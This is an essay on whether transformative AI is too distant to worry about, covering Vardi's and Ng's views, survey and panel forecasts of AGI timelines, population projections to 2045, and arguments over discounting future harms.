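# Is transformative AI too far off to worry about? The argument from distance and the welfare of the next generation

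## The objection that the danger is too far away

The objection from distance is the claim that people can set aside concerns about artificial intelligence because the events they fear are decades away. Critics have raised it against warnings about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, for instance by doing most human work. They have also raised it against warnings about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. One danger can occur without the other, since machines might take over nearly all paid work and leave everyone alive.

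Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University in Texas, gave an early, brief answer to the objection in *The Consequences of Machine Intelligence* (2012), an essay for The Atlantic. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, had written in 1956 that machines would be capable of any work a man can do, and Vardi thought the progress of the following decades suggested Simon was right. He did not expect this very soon, but he wrote that by 2045 machines would be capable of "a very significant fraction" of human work, and perhaps all of it. He offered no model or survey to support the date. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had picked the same year for the "singularity", a runaway growth of machine intelligence, though Vardi distanced himself from Kurzweil's followers and their hopes of immortality.

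Vardi had asked others what people would do all day in such a world, and found none of the replies satisfying. Some called him a Luddite, which he dismissed as a personal attack. Others pointed out that machines have destroyed jobs since the industrial revolution and that new jobs have kept appearing. He answered that nineteenth-century machines competed with human muscle, while today's compete with the human brain, and robots combine the two. Others looked forward to leisure, as the economist John Maynard Keynes did in 1930 when he imagined a 15-hour working week by 2030. Vardi doubted that even 15 hours of work would be left. He also believed that work is essential to human well-being, and that billions of people could not live at leisure without a radical restructuring of the economy. In *The Future of Work*, a later post for Communications of the ACM, he separated these worries, arguing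 that a society that solved the economic problem would still have to find out whether people can live a good life without work.

The last reply Vardi reported was that the danger is too far away to worry about. He called this unacceptable. "2045 is merely a generation away from us," he wrote. "We cannot shirk responsibility from concerns for the welfare of the next generation." He gave no further argument, but he was not asking for much. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had proposed in 2000 that researchers give up some kinds of knowledge as too dangerous to pursue. Vardi was not sure he would go that far, and mainly wanted people to start discussing the consequences. A duty to think ahead requires little, so it is easier to defend against the objection than a duty to stop building the machines.

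### Andrew Ng and overpopulation on Mars

A famous version of the objection comes from Andrew Ng, who taught AI at Stanford and built AI systems at Google before moving to the Chinese search company Baidu. When a reporter asked him about the fear that AI might wipe out the human race, in Splinter's 2015 interview *The case against killer robots*, Ng replied that he does not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he does not work on overpopulation on Mars.

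Ng went on to support the line with an argument, though it sounds like a joke when quoted on its own. He said that hundreds of years from now, when people have (he hoped) colonized Mars, overpopulation there might be a serious problem. Pollution might be killing the colonists, and somebody might ask him how he could fail to care about them. His answer was that "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He said evil AI might also be hundreds or thousands of years away, so far that "I don't know how to productively work on that".

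Ng did give a reason for thinking human-level AI was a long way off. The translation programs of the day had been trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text available, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and they still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. Ng concluded that human beings must learn by a very different method, and that researchers would need significantly different algorithms. This was a fair reason in 2015 to think something was missing. It gives much weaker support to a figure of hundreds of years, because nobody knows in advance how long a missing idea will take to find. When the reporter asked him what he foresaw 40 years out, Ng talked about the missing algorithms and gave no date.

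Ng's target was also narrower than people who borrow his comparison may realize. In the same interview he named the job market as the bigger worry and thought that smart machines might displace workers much faster than industrialization had displaced farm workers. A year later, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported a conference talk in which he repeated the Mars line and then predicted that AI would replace jobs "in the next couple of years". He suggested a basic income or, if the United States was not ready for one, paying people to study. His view therefore does not support using distance to dismiss Vardi's worry about work, because he expected trouble with jobs sooner than Vardi did. He also told the audience that he did not object to other people starting committees on killer robots but did not want to sit on one, which is closer to an account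 of how he chose to spend his own time than to advice that everyone should ignore the matter.

### Four claims inside the objection

The objection sounds like a single thought. It runs together four claims that need quite different evidence:

- The moral claim: harms count for less because they come later.
- The date claim: the events really are far off.
- The timing claim: nobody can do anything useful about them yet.
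- The attention claim: attention to distant dangers harms people who need help now.

Even if the danger is a century away, its distance alone doesn't show that we shouldn't worry about it. That conclusion also requires that later harms matter less, that early work is wasted, or that worrying harms people today. Each of these claims would give some reason to set the matter aside, but the reason could be weak or strong. Someone who gives a harm in 2045 half the weight of the same harm today still has to take it into account, and half the weight of a catastrophe may be plenty of reason to worry.

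The claims also support one another. The further off the machines are, the less researchers know about how they will work, and the more plausible it becomes that early effort is wasted. Ng relied on both the date claim and the timing claim. Somebody who accepts a date around mid-century, rather than Ng's centuries, therefore has a harder time defending the timing claim too. Ng did not make the moral claim, since in his story the deaths on Mars are a pressing issue once they happen. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has attacked Ng's comparison on the question of timing.

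Vardi answered the moral claim by appealing to a duty that most people accept, that the living owe something to the next generation. He said that a gap of one generation does not cancel this duty. He asserted the duty without arguing for it. An economist who discounts future benefits at a yearly rate could accept the duty and still ask how much it demands.

Vardi took the date of 2045 for granted. Someone who accepts Ng's estimate of hundreds of years would consider the phrase "merely a generation" false, and nothing in Vardi's answer would change their mind. But his forecast has at least stayed near the middle of the century for 14 years, rather than moving later as time passed. In March 2026 he told Liron Shapira, in *AI Will Take Our Jobs But SPARE Our Lives*, an episode of the podcast Doom Debates, that he would bet money against human-level AI by 2030, "but I will not bet against 2050".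 He also called all such dates very speculative.

The 2012 answer leaves the timing claim open, because a duty to the next generation does not show that there was anything useful to do for it in 2012. Vardi addressed timing more directly in February 2016. He said that society needs to confront the question "before it is upon us", according to *When machines can do any job, what will humans do?* (2016), a Rice University news release. He must have meant that an answer takes time to prepare. This is plausible for something like restructuring an economy, but showing that the work should already have begun would require an estimate of how long it takes.

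He did not address the attention claim in the essay either. At a scientific meeting in Washington that same month in 2016, GeekWire reported, he complained that automation and employment was "nowhere on the radar screen" in a presidential election year. If he was right, politicians were then giving the subject too little attention for it to crowd out much else. Giving it more might still have drawn attention away from other issues.

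Vardi has since replied differently, by denying that the danger is distant. In *A World Without Work*, an interview with the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), he described former car workers as a lost generation and said that "the future is now". He used almost the same words to Davey (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*. Where this reply is true, it refutes the claim about dates and greatly weakens the others. But it applies only to kinds of harm that have already begun. Factory job losses to automation are evidence about routine work, rather weak evidence about whether machines will do most work in 2045, and no evidence about extinction.

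Vardi thinks extinction is very unlikely. When Shapira pressed him for a number, he put the chance of it by 2050 at less than 1 percent, while remarking that people make such figures up. He put the chance that humanity is "screwed" at about 50 percent, by which he meant mass unemployment, political resentment and people losing the habit of thinking hard. He had still signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. He told Shapira he signed because he wanted society to have some control over the technology, which he thought the pursuit of profit was driving.

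### Who will be there in 2045

When Vardi wrote his essay, 2045 was 33 years away, about a generation. In December 2026, it is 19 years away. A child born in 2026 will turn 19 in 2045, about the age when people start university or their first job. A worker who is 40 now will be 59 and, in many countries, still some years short of a pension.

Population projections by the United Nations make it possible to estimate how many of the people now alive will see that year. The figures come from the UN's 2024 edition, which is still the latest because, as The Overpopulation Project's *World Population Day 2026 offers little cheer* (2026) explains, the UN has postponed the next one to 2027. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives a projected 8,335 million people on January 1, 2027. The yearly deaths in Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2026) add up to 1,341 million from that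 day to the end of 2044. Now assume, to be cautious, that every one of those deaths falls on somebody who was already living at the start of 2027. Then the share of survivors is

(8,335 − 1,341) / 8,335 = 0.84

and at least 84 percent of the people now alive will live to see 2045. The true share must be a little higher, because some of the dead will be children born in the meantime. The UN projects 2,421 million births over these 18 years. If one in 20 of those children died before 2045, the share would rise to about 85 percent.

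The same method works for later dates, for readers who find 2045 too early:

| Year | Age of a child born in 2026 | Age of a worker who is 40 now | Share of people now alive who reach the start of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2045 | 19 | 59 | at least 84% |
| 2050 | 24 | 64 | at least 79% |
| 2060 | 34 | 74 | at least 67% |
| 2070 | 44 | 84 | at least 54% |

The UN assumes no AI catastrophe and no sudden leap in medicine. That seems the right assumption here, since the question is who would be alive when such an event happened. Those people would not necessarily be harmed by it. For example, job losses would not directly affect most people who are 84 in 2070, because they will not be looking for work.

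Roughly three-quarters of the 9.415 billion people expected to be alive at the start of 2045 have already been born. If the next generation means people who are children now or will be born in the next two decades, it makes up about half of that population, and today's adults make up nearly all the rest. *How many children under 5 worldwide?* (Liu, 2024) gives the UN's figure of 2.4 billion people under 18 in 2025, and births up to 2045 add another 2.4 billion, before subtracting deaths.

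This changes Vardi's argument somewhat. He appealed to responsibility for other people, which was perhaps the natural way to put it in 2012. Readers in their thirties today do not need to feel any such responsibility to take an interest in 2045, because the welfare at stake includes their own. The appeal to the next generation is needed mainly for older readers and for dates late in the century. If Ng's figure of hundreds of years were right, the last column of the table would be zero, and the whole case would rest on what people owe to those not yet born.

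### A generation and the very long term

Vardi's position is different from longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. Longtermists think about centuries, millennia and beyond, and much of their case depends on the enormous number of people who might live in that time. Many people resist longtermism because they doubt that anyone has duties to people who may never exist, or that anyone can foresee the effects of an action a thousand years later. Whether or not these doubts are justified, they apply much less to a date 19 years away. The children who will be looking for work in 2045 are mostly alive already, and a couple who take out a 30-year mortgage this month will still be paying it off then.

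Vardi thinks distance matters at some point. When his conversation with Shapira turned to the death of the sun, a billion years from now, he dismissed it as "too abstract and far out". He proposed a thousand years as a sensible span over which to ask whether humanity will survive. His 2012 essay didn't need to look nearly that far ahead, so a reader can reject the thousand-year span and still accept the essay's argument.

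Both outlooks would treat human extinction as a catastrophe. If AI killed everyone in 2050, someone who cares only about people living at the time would count about 9.6 billion deaths, while a longtermist would also count the loss of all the generations that would have followed. They may disagree about how likely extinction has to be before it deserves much effort, since the longtermist can multiply even a tiny probability by a vast future. On the narrower count, the case for effort depends more on the probability. At 1 percent, the ceiling Vardi gave for 2050, the expected toll is about 96 million deaths, slightly more than the 92 million deaths from all causes that the UN projects for that year. At 0.01 percent, it is just under a million.

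## What forecasts say about the date

Neither Vardi's estimate of 2045 nor Ng's of hundreds of years rested on much evidence. Researchers have since collected thousands of forecasts, some from people who build AI and some from people who have forecast other things well. The forecasts differ by decades, partly because forecasters mean different things by human-level AI and partly because they disagree even when they mean the same thing.

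### Three surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, has run the best-known survey of the field four times, in 2016 and every year from 2022 to 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first round, in which 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted replied. All of those contacted had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the next two rounds, which drew 738 replies in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, when the survey expanded from two publication venues to six.

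The researchers asked most respondents when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked a smaller group when machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions concern what machines could do, whether or not employers choose to use them. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and the researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The table shows when the averaged probability reaches 50 percent.

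| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The two dates ought to be close together. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. The date for occupations therefore cannot sensibly be later than the date for tasks, yet in all three rounds it was later by roughly a lifetime.

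Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they mention two differences between the questionnaires. Only people who got the task question were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before people answered the question about all occupations, they had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of a job that would be among the last to go. Picturing a specific job, such as a surgeon's, may bring to mind obstacles that people overlook when they are asked about "every task".

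At least one of the survey's two answers, 2047 and 2116, is wrong by decades, and nothing in the survey shows which. Many respondents seem to have had no settled date in mind and worked one out to fit the question. A reader can correctly quote the same survey for reassurance (2116) or alarm (2047). Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that the 2047 figure had circulated far more widely.

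Smaller changes of wording also mattered. Half of the respondents named the year by which they saw a 50 percent chance, and the other half gave the chance by a fixed year. In 2023, the typical respondent in the first group answered 20 years to the task question. The typical respondent in the second group gave only a 30 percent chance within 20 years, and reached 50 percent at 40 years. In 2016, researchers with a first degree from Asia expected machines to do every task within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with one from North America, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority and citation counts did not predict the answer.

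Adamczewski combined the 2023 respondents' answers about tasks and occupations and took medians instead of averages. This gave a 20 percent chance of full automation becoming feasible by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. He had little confidence that medians were the better choice, but he was confident that reports of the survey should show how much the respondents disagreed. The middle half of them put the chance by 2048 between 1 and 60 percent. For occupations, the answers for 2080 and 2100 clustered near zero and near certainty, so a middle figure reflects few respondents' views. Some respondents shared Ng's view. Of the researchers who named a year for all occupations, roughly 15 percent said a 50 percent chance was at least 200 years away.

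### Forecasts made in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, together with superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the answers from April 20 to May 11, 2026. AGI, for this question, is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

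- It outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by the standards of 2025, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, with a median year of 2047.

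People who quote the year 2050 often drop the condition. Putting it back in lowers the probabilities:

- by 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20
- by 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40
- by 2065: 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60

This estimate is rough, because multiplying the medians of separate answers may not give an exact result, but it suggests that the experts' unconditional even-odds year is in the late 2050s.

The question is also about what the panelists will agree on, and they may not agree until some years after the machine exists. A similar problem arose with *Introducing LEAP*, and after readers criticized it, the Forecasting Research Institute reworded a result about rapid AI progress by 2030. The average expert had expected 23 percent of panelists to say that the world matched that scenario, which is not the same as giving the scenario a 23 percent chance.

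The panel also answered a question closer to transformative AI itself. Panelists estimated AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Experts gave an average probability of 35 percent to level 8 and 35 percent to levels 9 and 10 combined. The figure for levels 9 and 10 is well above the 20 percent they implied for AGI by 2039. Apparently many of them think AI could change society as much as farming did without first meeting the institute's definition of AGI, in which case a late date for AGI would not be very reassuring.

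Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company Google DeepMind, gives a much earlier date. In October he expected AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* (2026). He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. He can see systems that outsiders cannot, but his company gains when investors and recruits believe that AGI is near, which is a reason to discount his forecast somewhat.

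The most detailed case for an early date comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on November 10 that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They mean a system so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Respondents to the 2016 survey, by contrast, put the automation of AI researchers 80 to 124 years away, depending on the region where they had studied.

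The group changed its mind because METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's AI progress was running at about twice its historical rate, mostly thanks to help from AI. Lifland and colleagues worked out that AI alone accounted for a factor of 1.7. They then extended several recent trends, such as the share of research tasks that AI handles at Anthropic, and these simple projections put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. The evidence comes largely from one company, METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, and the group wrote quickly and warned of possible errors. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4 percent. That surprise is a reason to take the speed-up seriously and to be cautious about the next date the group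 derives from its models.

Definitions explain only part of the gap between 2028 and 2050. AI that can automate all white-collar work would come at least close to the institute's definition of AGI. The AI Futures Project gives such AI about an even chance of arriving before 2028, while the median expert on the panel gave AGI a 25 percent chance by 2039, even assuming it comes this century. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from timing, since the panel replied in the spring, half a year before METR published its estimate.

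### How the dates have moved

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argued in an April 2025 essay for her newsletter that even "long" timelines had become startlingly short (Toner (2025), in *Rising Tide*). Before ChatGPT, people with "short timelines" argued that there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within 10 or 20 years. People with "long timelines" replied that there was no evidence for it in the next 30 years or so, and that everyone should concentrate on present problems such as bias and surveillance. Toner thought this a sensible debate at the time. Expecting human-level AI in the first half of the century was a bold claim then, and she recalled a 2016 post that took 8,500 words to argue for a chance of more than 10 percent by 2036.

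In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord, who advises planning for a broad range of dates, illustrates the new usage by choosing Ege Erdil to represent long timelines. Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median date of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Vardi chose the same year in 2012, and people told him it was too far away to worry about. That date has moved from the early end of respectable opinion to the late end of the debate among specialists. At the early end of that debate, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

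A reader of Toner's essay objected that timelines had shortened only in the tech circles she knew. He wrote that two months earlier, someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them. They laughed, and one replied "not in our lifetimes". The reader conceded that physicists might not know the latest AI, but he thought AI people might equally underestimate physics. His objection is a fair warning about whose opinions get counted, though the reaction of one group of physicists is weak evidence about the date.

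Forecasts have moved both earlier and later. Between 2016 and 2022, the surveyed date for AI that can do every task shifted by only one year, and researchers moved their predictions for 15 of 18 narrower milestones later. Then ChatGPT appeared, and in one year the date for every task moved 13 years earlier. During 2025, many forecasters pushed their dates back again. Greenblatt (2025) gives a sense of why in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He had thought that by August of that year models might complete half of the programming tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. Progress was somewhat faster than the historical trend, but without any of the very large jumps he had considered possible. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the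 pace they had described.

Forecasts moved earlier in 2026. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August the AI Futures Project judged that progress was running at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace, and the sudden move to 2027 followed in November. In April Hassabis called AGI very likely within five years, in June he said three to five years, and in October he said two to three, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report. Forecasters who move their dates later one year and earlier the next are reacting to the latest results, and they could move them later again if progress in 2027 disappoints them.

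Checking forecasts that have come due is more informative than watching people change their minds. METR measures how long a software task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model's success rate drops below a given level. In the spring of 2026, the best figure at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute panel predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

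That was one of many such errors. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own as a member of the panel. He had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. Models reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined revenue of 90 billion dollars a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed 100 billion in July. In Grace's fourth survey, in December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Those are seven famous questions with a million-dollar reward each, and OpenAI announced an AI solution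 to one of them in September 2026.

By Todd's count, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts did a little better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. These results make the panel's 2050 date less reassuring, since the same kind of forecasters produced it. They do not show that 2050 is too late, however, because most of the errors concern tests with clear right answers, where models have advanced fastest. Todd notes that most forecasters also expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and they have been right about that.

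### The record of failed predictions

Sceptics can point to a longer record, in which forecasts erred in the other direction, putting advances too early. The most famous of these forecasts is Herbert Simon's. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, published in 1965 (not 1956, as Vardi dated the forecast), he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1985 they were still far from able to. Simon had helped to write one of the first AI programs, which proved theorems in logic, and he knew as much about the subject as anyone at the time.

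More recent predictions have failed too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous scorecard of prominent predictions, had graded five by September 2026, four of them as misses. Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021. Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected it to write 90 percent of code by then, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce that year. The one correct prediction was that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The sample is small and unrepresentative, and some of the misses look more like delays. Todd found that when company leaders said something would happen within six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

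The sceptic can accept all of this and still make a strong argument. Simon saw a machine do something that had seemed to require high intelligence, and concluded that everything else would follow soon. A person who predicts the end of office work from a mathematics score of 94 percent is reasoning in a similar way. Forecasters could keep underestimating benchmark results, as they have for 18 months, and still be decades too early in predicting when machines will do "any work a man can do". The gap between the evidence and the conclusion is smaller than it was in 1965, though. Nobody was paying for Simon's theorem prover, while by the summer of 2026 customers were paying two AI companies 100 billion dollars a year.

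A rule that goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough idea of how much weight the failures deserve on their own. Suppose people have tried for *n* years without success, and someone began with no idea how likely success was in any one year. The chance of success in the next *k* years is then *k* / (*n* + *k* + 1). AI research as a named field dates from a workshop in 1956, which was 70 years ago, and 2045 is 19 years away:

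19 / (70 + 19 + 1) = 0.21

The rule gives a high estimate because it implies an even chance of success in the first year. A sceptic who put that chance at only 1 in 300 would replace the 1 in the denominator with 299, and the result would drop to 5 percent. Both figures leave out what people have learned about how to build AI, including what present systems can do. A history of nothing but failure would therefore justify a low probability for 2045, but only a very pessimistic starting point would make it negligible.

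### What a survey can establish about a date

A large survey measures opinion precisely, but not necessarily the date. The range of error around the average answer was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, but Grace and colleagues point out that this was because the sample was larger, not because respondents agreed more. Most of them had read the same papers and seen the same products appear, so a thousand more answers would add little independent evidence.

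Todd (2025) concluded that there are no real experts on the arrival of AGI, only groups with different weaknesses. AI researchers know the technology but have no special training in forecasting. Superforecasters have shown their skill mostly on questions that resolve within a few years, and on AI they have recently done worse than the researchers. Nobody has made enough 20-year forecasts about AI, and waited long enough, for their accuracy to be measured.

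Even a correct date for AGI would not establish when the harms begin. Employers might take years to adopt machines that could already do the work, and governments might slow development, a possibility the AI Futures Project deliberately leaves out of its forecasts. But AI could also do serious damage well before it can do every job.

Surveys do show which dates informed people take seriously. Anyone who dismisses the danger because it is distant has to be confident that little will happen by mid-century. About a quarter of the researchers surveyed in 2023 were that confident, giving full automation less than a 1 percent chance of being feasible by 2048. Another quarter gave it more than 60 percent. No survey can prove the first group wrong, but anyone who relies on their view needs a reason to think they judged better than their colleagues. The poor record of past forecasts isn't such a reason,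 because it weakens the case for confidence in a late date as much as in an early one.

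## Whether a harm counts for less because it comes later

Someone can accept that transformative AI will arrive around 2045 and still think a harm in 2045 matters less than the same harm today. Economists routinely make this kind of judgement using a discount rate, the percentage by which they reduce the weight of a benefit or harm for each year it lies in the future. The rate combines several reasons for giving the future less weight, and only one of them is the delay itself.

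### The Ramsey rule

The usual formula goes back to Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who asked in 1928 how much of its income a nation should save. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, introduce the problem through two people who both end up poor. One is happy to wait and, because savings grow, keeps postponing the day of spending and lives like a miser. The other cares only about the present and borrows until nothing is left. A sensible plan lies somewhere between them. Ramsey did not write the rule for finding it in its modern form, which is

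r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate for consumption, meaning the goods and services people enjoy. The other terms are:

- δ (delta) is pure time preference, the part of the rate that marks down welfare only because it comes later.
- η (eta) measures how fast extra income loses its value as people grow richer. If η is 1, doubling a person's income halves the value of an extra dollar to that person. If η is 2, doubling it cuts the value to a quarter.
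- g is the yearly growth of consumption per person.

With δ at 0.5 percent, η at 1 and growth at 1.6 percent, the discount rate is 0.5 + 1 × 1.6 = 2.1 percent, most of which comes from growth. A person could hold that everyone's welfare matters equally, whenever they live, and still discount at 1.6 percent, because growth makes later people richer and an extra dollar does less for a richer person.

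The full rate r therefore applies to money and to things people can trade for money. Only δ applies to pain and death, because they are losses of welfare itself. Much of the disagreement about distant harms comes from applying r to these losses.

### What discounting does in 19 years

At a yearly rate r, a harm of 100 that occurs after *t* years counts today as 100 / (1 + r)^*t*. The results depend heavily on *t*:

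| Discount rate | In 19 years (2045) | In 100 years | In 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83 | 37 | 0.7 |
| 2% | 69 | 14 | 0.005 |
| 5% | 40 | 0.8 | 3 billionths |

Discounting at any of these rates gives a harm in the year 2526 almost no weight. If Andrew Ng was right that dangerous AI is hundreds of years away, an economist who discounts at 2 percent could justifiably ignore it. But the same economist has to give a harm in 2045 more than two-thirds of its full weight.

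Even very high discount rates do not make a harm in 2045 negligible. For twenty years, the United States government required a 10 percent return on public investments, a figure the economist Kenneth Arrow called indefensible in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment* (1995). At 10 percent, a harm of 100 in 2045 still counts as 16. Reducing it to 1 would take a rate of just over 27 percent a year. The economist Martin Weitzman once asked more than 2,000 colleagues what rate to use for climate policy, and *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) reports that the highest answer was 27 percent.

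The best-known dispute over discounting also matters less for a harm in 2045 than for one a century away. In his 2006 review of the economics of climate change, Nicholas Stern used a rate of about 1.4 percent, while his critic William Nordhaus preferred about 4.5 percent. A harm a century away counts twenty times as much at Stern's rate as at Nordhaus's, and the two men reached very different views about how fast to cut emissions. A harm in 2045 counts less than twice as much at Stern's rate, keeping 77 percent of its weight rather than 43 percent.

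### The chance that nobody survives to benefit

People who reject pure time preference usually accept one reason for a small positive δ, which is that a benefit planned for 2045 is worth nothing if humanity has died out by then. Stern set δ at 0.1 percent a year solely to allow for this risk. Over the 19 years to 2045, the risk adds up to just under 2 percent, so a harm of 100 counts as about 98.

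This reason is easy to misuse when the subject is AI. Beard and Kaczmarek stress that the discount should cover only the background risk, the part that the decision under discussion cannot change. Suppose a government is considering a program to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone. If it discounted the program's benefits by that same chance, the program would look less worthwhile the more it was needed.

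Uncertainty about the forecast can lead to a similar mistake. In *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate*, the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit (1981) distinguished two questions that people often confuse: whether a prediction about the further future is less likely to be right, and whether the event would matter less if the prediction were right. Someone who sees a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 should multiply the harm they think it would cause by 0.4. Discounting it again because 2050 is hard to foresee would count the same doubt twice. Parfit added that doubt does not grow at a fixed percentage every year, so a discount rate represents it poorly.

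### The case against pure time preference

Once probability and growth have been accounted for separately, δ needs its own justification. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that the time at which people live cannot affect the value of their happiness. Ramsey called the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and put it down to a weak imagination. The economist Roy Harrod described pure time preference as "a polite expression for rapacity and the conquest of reason by passion".

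Nordhaus suspected that this was merely inherited from British utilitarianism, the doctrine that the right act produces the most total welfare. Mogensen replies in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?* that utilitarianism's opponents say the same. John Rawls, its most prominent critic in the twentieth century, saw no grounds for discounting future well-being merely because it comes later. Both sides argue that a person's date of birth does not make them less deserving, or make hunger or illness easier to bear, so it cannot justify caring less about them.

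To support the argument, Tyler Cowen and Parfit asked readers to imagine turning 21 and learning that they have a fatal cancer because Cleopatra wanted more dessert one evening. At a pure time preference of 1 percent a year, one death in Cleopatra's time outweighs about 700 million deaths now. Almost nobody would accept that. But the example is forceful because the discount compounds over two thousand years, and a defender of discounting could say it shows only that δ should not stay constant for so long. Over 19 years at the same rate, one death today outweighs 1.2 deaths in 2045. That sounds much less absurd, but the defender still has to give a reason for counting the later deaths for less.

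### The case for it

One proposed reason to discount later harms is that people are impatient. They borrow at interest to have things sooner, and perhaps a democratic government ought to respect what its citizens want. But a shopper who borrows to buy a television will repay the loan herself, whereas many of the people affected in 2045 by a policy made today will have had no say in it, because they are now children or not yet born. Arrow argued similarly that decisions about climate change are matters of moral obligation rather than self-interest. He also noted that the market evidence need not lead to high discount rates. Short-term US Treasury bills, the safest investment available, earned about 1 percent a year above inflation between 1889 and 1978.

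Arrow's own reason for accepting pure time preference was different, and economists have found it more persuasive. He thought that treating all generations equally would demand an intolerable amount of saving. Suppose that each unit of capital produces α units of output a year, forever, and that people save a share *s* of output. Capital and consumption then both grow at the rate *s*α. The return on saving is α, so with δ at zero the Ramsey rule becomes

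α = η*s*α, and therefore *s* = 1/η

Arrow took η to be 1.5 or less, which means people should save at least two-thirds of their income. He called this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation" and concluded, very tentatively, that δ should be about 1 percent.

The argument shows that something is wrong with the result, but it is much less clear that δ is the remedy. With pure time preference included, the same model gives *s* = (α − δ) / ηα. If capital earns 5 percent and δ is Arrow's 1 percent, people should still save 53 percent of their income. Lowering that to 25 percent would take a δ of about 3 percent. The model itself may be the problem, since one with diminishing returns to capital would generally imply less saving at any δ.

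Parfit preferred to state directly the underlying belief that no generation has to make more than a certain sacrifice for later ones. He pointed out that a discount rate misrepresents this belief. Suppose people could prevent either a minor catastrophe soon or a major one later, and both options required the same sacrifice. Someone who discounts steeply enough would still choose to prevent the minor one. The worry about sacrifice also depends on an endless line of generations, each adding to what the present one owes. A duty only to the next generation has a limited number of beneficiaries, so it cannot grow without limit in this way.

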